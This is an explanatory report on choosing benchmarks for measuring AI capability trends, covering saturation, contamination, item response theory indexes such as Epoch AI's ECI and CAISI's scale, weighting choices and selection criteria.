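# Choosing Benchmarks for AI Capability Trend Analysis, Including Private and Newly Built Test Sets

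## Why capability trends are measured with many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Buyers and developers use these scores to choose between current models, and analysts compare old and new scores to estimate how fast AI systems are improving. One benchmark is not enough to measure a trend over several years, because models eventually score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further improvement. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number computed from all its scores.

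A score is meaningful only relative to the tasks in the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Because FrontierMath is so much harder, the lower score doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at mathematics. Small benchmarks also give noisy scores. The first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had 48 unpublished problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19%, plus or minus 6 points.

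### Reasoning tasks and software tasks

A reasoning task is a question with an answer that a program can check. In FrontierMath, the model reads a problem, works through it in text, may run short Python programs, and finally submits a function that returns its answer, often a whole number. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a right answer gets one point, a wrong or missing answer gets none, and the attempt ends after a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Answers are easy to mark and don't depend on a grader's opinion. But the score doesn't reflect the quality of the argument, so a model that guesses a pattern from numerical examples gets the same point as a model with a proof.

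In a software task, the model receives a body of code and an instruction, such as to fix a bug, and edits the files. The testers then run automated tests on the new code and count the task as solved if the tests pass. The model usually works as an agent, opening files, running commands, reading error messages and trying again. Researchers call the software that supplies the tools, the prompts and this working loop a scaffold, or harness, and the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. A scaffold can include detailed instructions. According to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, the company ran Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode with an added message that told it to avoid needless test files and to follow the conventions of the code it was editing.

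Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that most existing benchmarks set narrow tasks. Some set broader tasks, such as MirrorCode, which requires a model to write a large software package from scratch.

Models rank differently on mathematics and software engineering benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used Epoch's index to score models separately by field. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Across all benchmarks, Astra led 166 to 164, a margin small enough that an index with more coding benchmarks could have had a different leader.

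### Why one benchmark cannot carry a long trend

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. A benchmark also can't separate models that are too weak for it, because they all score close to zero. The scores below come from Epoch's data on three mathematics benchmarks. One of these, OTIS Mock AIME, is a set of practice problems for an American high-school competition. A dash marks a missing score.

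| Model and release date | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| Llama 2-7B (July 2023) | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 91% | 7% | – |
| o1-mini, high effort (September 2024) | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | – | 6% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | – | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high effort (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

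GSM8K separates Llama 2 from GPT-4 very well but barely separates GPT-4 from later models. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that when OpenAI introduced this kind of exam five years ago, its system scored 55% and a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023, models had little room left to improve on it. GPT-4o, Mistral Medium 3 and o1-mini appear equally weak on FrontierMath, although their OTIS Mock AIME scores range from 6% to 47%. An analyst using only GSM8K would have seen progress stop in 2023, and one using only FrontierMath would have seen almost none before the end of 2024. Models with scores on two benchmarks can be used to place both on one scale, which is called linking. GPT-4 links GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-5 links OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath.

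FrontierMath Tier 4 went through the whole cycle in fourteen months. Epoch added it in July 2025 with fifty research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, spending weeks on a question from their own speciality. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best score at launch was about 5%, and that Epoch warned on its page of sample problems that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

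Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compared systems that ran with large amounts of computing power, and GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 unpublished problems, or 13%. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, up from a previous best of 19%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

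In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version of 12 June fixed twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. On this corrected set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and in September OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

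The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test. A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures, so the highest possible score on the old set was below 100%, and part of the jump from 38% to 75% came from correcting the problems. Epoch AI had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running into it. But these changes cannot explain most of the overall rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had correctly solved all twelve of the problems that Epoch later repaired, it would have scored only about a third on the corrected set.

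What the corrected set can no longer do is measure anything better than Astra. Two of the 43 problems are public and do not count, and 97.6% is what forty right answers out of forty-one come to. QbitAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% where OpenAI's table has 87.8%, and that whole difference is one problem. Epoch declared the tier saturated once Astra had solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. (Astra's score stays below 100% because Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has managed it in any run.)

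Scores on Epoch's next benchmark again start near zero. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, which a system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. By QbitAI's count, Astra had solved two by mid-September.

First Proof (2026) tests AI on batches of research mathematics problems, and expert reviewers grade the full written solutions. In the third batch, reported on 14 October 2026, Astra on its own solved seven of ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a scaffold built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Both scores were two higher than in the previous batch. Every problem was solved by at least one system, so this format may soon be saturated too.

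### Contamination, targeting and unpublished test sets

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model can partly recall answers it was meant to work out. OpenAI raised this possibility about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the vulnerabilities were old enough that a model could have read about them, so OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version. The newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit, so the drop does not directly measure contamination.

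Targeting means training or tuning a model for the kind of task a benchmark contains, without necessarily using its items. This can improve the model's underlying ability, just as a student can learn a subject by working through past exams. Targeting makes a trend misleading when the score rises faster than the ability behind it. Epoch AI uses the slang term "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which developers pursue high scores while their models lag in the abilities being tested.

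Benchmark makers can guard against contamination by keeping their items unpublished. Such a benchmark is called private, non-public or held-out, and it is also proprietary if a company or institute owns it and controls who may run it. However, testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the developer's servers. An unpublished benchmark is called semi-private if its items may have reached a few outside parties in this or a similar way. Keeping items unpublished protects less against targeting, because a developer can prepare a model using similar problems without seeing the real ones.

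FrontierMath blurs these categories. Epoch AI has published only twelve of its problems, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems in the first version, with solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. It reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few problems the gap could easily be due to chance.

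### The four choices behind a trend line

Anyone who draws a trend line for AI capability has to decide which benchmarks to include, which models and settings to count, how to combine the scores, and how to fit the line. Two analysts with the same results can get different rates of progress if they differ on any one of these choices.

An index's benchmark mix, meaning its benchmarks and the weight each one carries, matters a good deal even within a single field. In OpenAI's table of coding results, Astra beats Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by only 74.1% to 73.8% on DeepSWE but by 57.9% to 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also varied by benchmark. First Proof cites an Epoch estimate that they trailed closed models by roughly four months on general benchmarks in May 2026, yet the open-weight system in First Proof's own October test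 solved none of the ten problems.

Which models to include depends partly on whom the trend is about. Many analysts include only frontier models, those that were the most capable when released, because cheap small models would lower the trend line. Test settings also affect the trend but are easier to overlook. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36% on OTIS Mock AIME in its plain setting and 78% when allowed 32,000 tokens for thinking. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, under the organisers' standard test and 99.9% with a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. A trend that switches settings halfway will show a jump caused by the switch rather than by a new model.

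Average scores are not comparable when models have been tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 averages 46.5% over GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-5 averages 59% over OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. These averages suggest a modest improvement, but on OTIS Mock AIME, the one benchmark they share, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 91%. The usual remedy is a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together. A single number for ability makes sense only if models that do well in one field tend to do well in others. Epoch AI finds that they do, though it does not claim to know why. Developers may be working on every field at once, or models may have some general ability, akin to IQ in humans.

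Raw percentages are a poor basis for a trend line because they cannot exceed 100%. Tier 4 scores rose by more than six points a month on average, and a straight line through them would pass 100% within a month of Astra's result. An index has no such ceiling, but the analyst still has to choose a period and decide whether the slope may change within it. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scores about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rises by about 10 points a year. Two lines that meet at Claude 3.5 Sonnet rise by about 3 points a year and then by about 18. Three models are far too few to settle whether progress sped up, but they show how much the estimated rate can depend on where the analyst lets the slope change.

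### Three capability indexes

The public index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI computes it for models with at least four benchmark scores, using results from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI uses the index to compare models released years apart and to detect whether progress is accelerating.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI evaluation unit of the US standards institute NIST, calculates its own index from both public and unpublished benchmarks. It uses the index to tell the US government how far Chinese models trail American ones.

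Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal version of the ECI called the AECI, which draws mostly on the company's own benchmarks. Anthropic consults it when its safety policy requires it to judge whether AI is speeding up AI development.

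## How scores from different benchmarks are put on one scale

Epoch AI and CAISI use item response theory (IRT) to estimate model ability and test difficulty together. IRT is a statistical method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Here the students are AI models, and each question is a whole benchmark for Epoch AI or a single task for CAISI.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

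Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score σ(0), or 50%, with more capable models scoring higher and less capable ones lower.

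Ho and colleagues started from the simpler idea that a model's score stays at 0% while the benchmark is too hard, rises in a straight line with capability, and stays at 100% once the benchmark is too easy. They expected the corners at 0% and 100% to be rounded in practice, as they are in the logistic curve.

The slope sets how quickly the score changes with capability around the 50% point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, to the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates similar models well but saturates soon, while a shallow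 one measures less precisely but over a wider range of capability.

An analyst can also solve the formula for capability when the benchmark's difficulty and slope are known: C = D + (1/α) × ln(score/(1 − score)). The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of success, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

### A worked example of linking

Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, each have a slope of 1. X has a difficulty of 0 and Y has a difficulty of 3. Three successive models have capabilities of 0, 2 and 4.

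| Model | Capability | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| New | 4 | 98% | 73% |

The two steps in capability are equal, but scores on X rise by 38 points and then by 10, so an analyst with only X would conclude that progress had slowed. On Y they rise by 22 points and then by 46, which looks like acceleration. A capability step of 2 raises the score a lot where it crosses the steep middle of the curve and only a little near either end.

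Now suppose nobody tested the old model on Y or the new model on X. Only the middle model has scores on both. The analyst knows both slopes are 1 and sets the difficulty of X at 0, but doesn't know how hard Y is.

The old model's 50% on X puts it at 0, and the middle model's 88% puts it at about 2. The middle model also scored 27% on Y, and ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so Y's difficulty is about 1 unit above the middle model's capability, at about 3. The new model's 73% on Y puts it about 1 unit above Y, at about 4. The old and new models are therefore about 4 units apart, although they have no benchmark in common. Without the middle model, Y could have any difficulty and the new model any capability.

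One linking model was enough here only because the slopes were known. If the slope of Y were unknown, the middle model's 27% would fit a benchmark with slope 0.5 and difficulty 4 just as well, and the estimate of the new model's capability would be 6. Testing the old model on Y too would determine the slope. Its score of 5% would be about 2 units of log-odds below the middle model's 27%, the same gap as on X, so the slopes would have to be equal. In practice, scores are noisy, and two linking models are far too few.

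A benchmark is useful for a long trend only if it shares several models with other benchmarks and its scores are well away from 0% and 100%. If the new model had scored 99% on X instead of 98%, its estimated capability would have risen by 0.7, about a third of the step from one model to the next. One extra point on Y, from 73% to 74%, would have raised the estimate by only 0.05. A score of exactly 100% corresponds to no finite capability. Scores near 0% cause the same problem, and Ho and colleagues think these scores made the newest benchmarks in their data look somewhat harder than they are.

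### Fitting the formula to real scores

With real models, nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. In a few seconds, a standard least-squares program adjusted all of these numbers together to make the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible.

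Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full quantity that the program minimises:

sum of (predicted score − observed score)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × (sum of all α², D² and C²)

M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. The second part is a small penalty, called regularisation, which Epoch AI added to make the fitting more efficient. It also pulls estimates towards zero when the scores barely determine them. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers' names or computing power, so any rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores alone.

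The penalty includes "− 2" because two of the numbers can be chosen freely. In the worked example, adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, since the formula uses only the difference between them. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so someone has to choose both, much as Celsius chose the freezing and boiling points of water.

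Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of common-sense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public index, the ECI, instead fixes these two models at 130 and 150. The 0.84 gap between them becomes 20 points, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Since the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than a model at 130.

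A single number per model predicts most scores reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The prediction errors show where models specialise. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images.

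### Correcting the scores before the fit

The formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but on many benchmarks they can't. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, random guessing gives a score of about 25%. Epoch AI rescales such scores so that guessing counts as zero, as described in its *Included benchmarks*. On the four-option test, a score of 62.5% becomes 50%, because it is halfway between 25% and 100%.

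Epoch AI makes a similar correction at the top of the range if it knows a benchmark's error rate. It puts the rate at 43% for Tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath and 40% for Tier 4. A model that solved every sound problem in Tiers 1–3 would have scored 57%, so Epoch treats 57% as the maximum. GPT-5's 27% then becomes about 47%. Without this correction, the fit would place a model that had saturated the benchmark only slightly above the benchmark's difficulty. The correction assumes models earn no points on flawed problems. If a model has scores on both the original and the corrected version, Epoch includes only the score from the corrected version in the fit.

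Many models have several scores on the same benchmark, from runs with different amounts of thinking or on different providers' servers. Epoch AI keeps the highest, because it wants to measure the upper end of what a model can do. This somewhat favors models tested in many settings, since the best of ten noisy runs tends to be higher than the best of two.

Ho and colleagues already required at least four scores per model. When they relaxed this requirement, most estimates stayed similar, but more models ended up implausibly high or low. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the corrections. A model that qualifies also keeps its scores outside this range. The stricter rule makes sense given the worked example, since four scores of 99% would provide very little information about a model's capability.

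### What the Bayesian version changed

Epoch AI reported on 4 November 2026 that it was moving the ECI to a Bayesian model, according to its staff page for Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index. The stated purpose was to better justify the uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

Epoch AI now fits the same formula with a Bayesian method instead of least squares. The Bayesian method assigns probabilities to a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, whereas least squares gives only one best value for each. Epoch publishes the mean capability as a model's ECI, along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

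The new version also handles noise differently. Least squares gives a five-point prediction error the same weight on every benchmark and at every score. The Bayesian model estimates a separate noise level, σ_b, for each benchmark, so benchmarks with erratic results have less influence on the index. In this model, the typical error is also smaller near the ends of the scale. At a predicted score of μ, it is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)). For a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, this is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

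Scores near either end of the curve still give less precise estimates of capability, because the curve is flat there. By these formulas, a score of 98% determines a model's capability about 3.6 times less precisely than a score of 50% on the same benchmark.

The fit also estimates how much slopes and noise levels usually vary across benchmarks. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope closer to the usual one, unless its scores clearly support a different slope.

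Epoch AI now sets the scale during the fit by requiring the benchmarks' difficulties to add up to zero and their slopes to multiply to one, instead of using a single benchmark as it did before. It then rescales every set of plausible values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

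The scores by field that Lee used for Astra still rely on the older least-squares method. To compute a mathematics score, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics results alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI warns that the method scales all fields to rise at the same overall pace. These scores can therefore show which models lead in mathematics, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering.

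### CAISI's model of single tasks

CAISI (2026) used a simpler formula on more detailed data in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. Statisticians call this one-parameter IRT, because difficulty is the only number that describes a task. CAISI chose it for its simplicity and because it predicted results well.

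CAISI doesn't need a slope for each benchmark, because its statistical model includes a difficulty for each task. Consider a benchmark with two tasks, both of difficulty 0. An AI model with capability 0 should score 50% on it, and one with capability 2 should score 88%. If the tasks instead have difficulties −3 and 3, the same two AI models should score 50% and 63%. A wider spread of difficulty makes the curve of score against capability shallower, and Epoch's slope captures this spread without data on individual tasks.

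Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable, especially for older benchmarks. This let them cover a longer period. CAISI runs the tests itself, so it has the results for individual questions and can keep the scaffold and token budgets comparable. It can also estimate a score from a subset of samples, as it did for DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond.

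On CAISI's published scale, each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight, and divides that weight equally among the benchmarks in the domain. The nine benchmarks that CAISI lists for DeepSeek therefore have the following weights.

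| Domain | Benchmarks | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified, PortBench | 10% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience, GPQA-Diamond | 10% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025, PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 | 6.7% |

The weighting rule keeps a domain from dominating the index just because it has many benchmarks, and a benchmark from dominating just because it has many tasks. But it also gives ARC-AGI-2, the only benchmark in its domain, three times the weight of any mathematics benchmark. Combining abstract reasoning and mathematics into one domain would change the index even if the results stayed the same. CAISI's trend chart draws on 16 benchmarks, so its weights are different.

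### Plain weighted averages

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the simpler approach of fixed weights. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists the weights for indexes aimed at particular professions. In the finance and accounting index, office work that takes many steps, such as building spreadsheets, counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. Reasoning and avoiding made-up figures count for 15% each, using business software for 10%, and reading long documents for 5%. The company bases these weights on how often each ability comes up in the profession's work.

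Readers can see exactly what such an index rewards, and adding a new model doesn't change the scores of old ones. Epoch AI instead fits all its data jointly, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. The ECI's weights are also harder to see, because they depend on how much each benchmark reveals about capability.

An average can track progress well over a limited period. In the worked example, weighting X and Y equally gives averages of about 27%, 57% and 86%, so the two steps look almost the same size. If X gets 80% of the weight, the average rises by 35 points and then by only 17, so the pace of progress seems to have halved. Even with equal weights, a further model with capability 6 would add only 12 points, because Y would also be close to saturation.

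The usual remedy is to replace the easy benchmarks. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved its main index to version 5, and thezvi found the new ratings more sensible in *AI #192*. But a new set of benchmarks starts a new scale, so older models need retesting before the trend can continue.

A missing score can reverse a ranking. CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini, so when each model's scores are averaged over its available domains, GPT-5.4 mini leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 65% to 63%. Over the four domains that both models completed, DeepSeek leads by about 67% to 65%. DeepSeek also has the higher IRT score from CAISI, 800 to 749, though the uncertainties are nearly as large as the gap.

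If every model had attempted every task, one-parameter IRT would rank the models in the same order as a weighted average with the same weights. Only the distances between the models would differ.

### Why splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

In the original Epoch fit, each benchmark score adds one squared error to the total, however many questions it is based on. A score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, counts as much as a score on the 48 unpublished problems of the first FrontierMath Tier 4. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately effectively doubles its weight, because the same questions then contribute two errors instead of one.

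Suppose a model scores 50% on benchmark P and 88% on benchmark Q, both with difficulty 0 and slope 1. If we ignore the small penalty term, the best fit predicts a score halfway between them, 69%, which corresponds to a capability of 0.8. If Q is split into two halves and the model scores 88% on each, the best fit becomes the average of 50%, 88% and 88%, which is about 75%. The capability rises to 1.1, even though the model has answered no more questions correctly.

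The same skill can be counted twice even when nobody splits a benchmark on purpose. Epoch's list includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and separate entries for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. The entries in each pair differ in difficulty, so each adds some information, but a developer whose models are unusually good at that kind of task gets credit for it twice. The Bayesian version reduces the influence of noisy benchmarks but still counts related benchmarks as separate evidence.

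CAISI's rule limits the effect of splitting a benchmark. If CAISI split one of its three mathematics benchmarks in two, that benchmark's share of the index would rise from 6.7% to 10%, but mathematics as a whole would stay at 20%. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the model to individual questions. Arbitrary splits would then be harmless, as long as the analyst didn't weight by benchmark. However, a benchmark with thousands of questions could dominate the fit.

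### Are equal steps equal gains in ability?

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In one sense this follows from the formula, because a 10-point rise multiplies a model's odds on any given benchmark by the same factor wherever it starts. That factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML.

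Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that equal steps on the common scale are not necessarily equal gains in ability. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the curve that converts scores into capability. Epoch AI chose the logistic curve by convention.

In the worked example, we can replace each capability C with S = e^C and each difficulty D with T = e^D. With a slope of 1, the formula becomes score = S/(S + T). The three models now stand at 1, 7.4 and 54.6 instead of 0, 2 and 4, and the benchmarks at 1 and 20.1. Every predicted score stays the same. The middle model's score on Y, for example, is still 7.4/(7.4 + 20.1), or 27%. But the steps between models are now 6.4 and 47.2, so steady progress has become rapid acceleration. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, because both predict the same scores.

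The research organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. In Epoch AI's comparison, a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of this time when the index launched. A steady rise in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's measure. Epoch AI acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

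Even if capability is measured by differences, the data don't clearly favour the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried the straight line with sharp corners, which fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. But on the logistic curve, a rise from 85% to 95% counts as three times the gain of a rise from 50% to 60%, while on the straight line the two gains are equal.

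Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since another reasonable curve would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models, not the broad picture. He worries more that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, models could move through them at a steady rate even while real progress slowed. Epoch's method can detect this from the slopes of the benchmarks' curves, but only by assuming that all the curves have the same shape, shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that this assumption holds for tests as different as chess puzzles and coding tasks. Without it, the scores determine only the order of the models.

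Lewis is right that the scores alone can't establish equal intervals, but the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 depends only on the order of the scores. Saying that progress doubled in speed in 2024 means comparing distances on different parts of the scale, and those distances depend on the choice of curve. An analyst who wants to make that claim should at least refit the data with another plausible curve and check that the acceleration is still there.

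## Criteria for selecting software and reasoning benchmarks

Item response theory will put any set of benchmarks on one scale, including badly made ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their index inherits the weaknesses of the benchmarks in it. They suggest that analysts who trust some benchmarks more than others make their own selection or give more weight to the ones they trust more. *BetterBench* (2024) drew 46 quality criteria from expert interviews and the research literature and scored 24 benchmarks on them, but an analyst who only wants a trend can get most of the benefit from nine questions.

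1. Do the models of interest score well above zero and well below the maximum?
2. Have enough older and newer models taken the test?
3. Do the tasks represent the skill that the benchmark claims to measure?
4. Are wrong answer keys and faulty tests rare?
5. Did every model have the same scaffold and token budget?
6. Did someone other than the model's developer do the scoring?
7. Does the benchmark measure something that the rest of the index doesn't?
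8. Can the analyst afford to run it on every important new model?
9. Did the analyst choose it before seeing the results?

### Epoch AI's inclusion rules

Epoch AI aims to collect benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It describes this as a general principle and sets no numerical thresholds. However, it strictly requires scores to run from 0 to 1. This rules out WebDev Arena and other leaderboards that use Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons and have no maximum.

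The index currently draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI takes the scores from three kinds of source.

| Source of scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench 2.0, METR Time Horizons |
| Developers' reports | 14 | GSM8K, MMLU, WinoGrande, Cybench |

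Epoch AI uses different criteria for benchmarks it runs itself and those run by others. For its own runs, it started with GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, which contains competition problems. Both were convenient to run, widely used and not yet saturated. It added OTIS Mock AIME as MATH Level 5 approached saturation. When it takes results from outside evaluators, it prefers rigorous tests of economically valuable work that would cost too much for Epoch AI to run.

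The third group contains the easier benchmarks. Thirteen of its 14 benchmarks date from before 2023, and Epoch AI added them because a wider range of difficulty makes the capability estimates more precise. Developers' own figures therefore probably matter most for the oldest models in the trend, while the newest models depend more on Epoch AI's runs and on outside leaderboards.

Developers can choose which results to publish, and Epoch AI acknowledges that an index built only from their reports could be biased. Its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they include low scores as well as high ones. The few direct comparisons are mostly reassuring. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs and attributed the gap to different test settings. In a separate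 check of several top models, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its GPQA scores and the developers' own. However, GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so this kind of check could easily miss a gap of a few points.

Ho and colleagues also excluded agents built specifically for one benchmark, which are common on SWE-bench Verified. These agents rarely have scores on other benchmarks, so they do little to help place benchmarks on a common scale, and a high score on that one benchmark would exaggerate their general capability.

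"Unsaturated" describes a benchmark when Epoch AI adds it to the index. GSM8K stays in the index long after saturation because Epoch AI needs it to place older models. SWE-bench Verified also stays, although Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its website.

### Measuring room and overlap

*A benchmark is a sensor* models Epoch AI's data to estimate how much precision a benchmark loses near the top of its range. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. At the 13 points a year that Ho and colleagues found for frontier models, the margin of error grows from about three weeks of progress to nearly four months. The exact figures depend on the paper's very simplified model, but a fivefold loss of precision is a good reason to stop relying on a benchmark before it is fully saturated.

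An analyst can check whether a benchmark has room to distinguish between models by counting how many from the period of interest score between 10% and 90%, the range Epoch AI uses to decide whether a model has enough informative scores. If most recent models score above 90%, the benchmark can still help compare older models, but the analyst needs a newer test to measure the current frontier.

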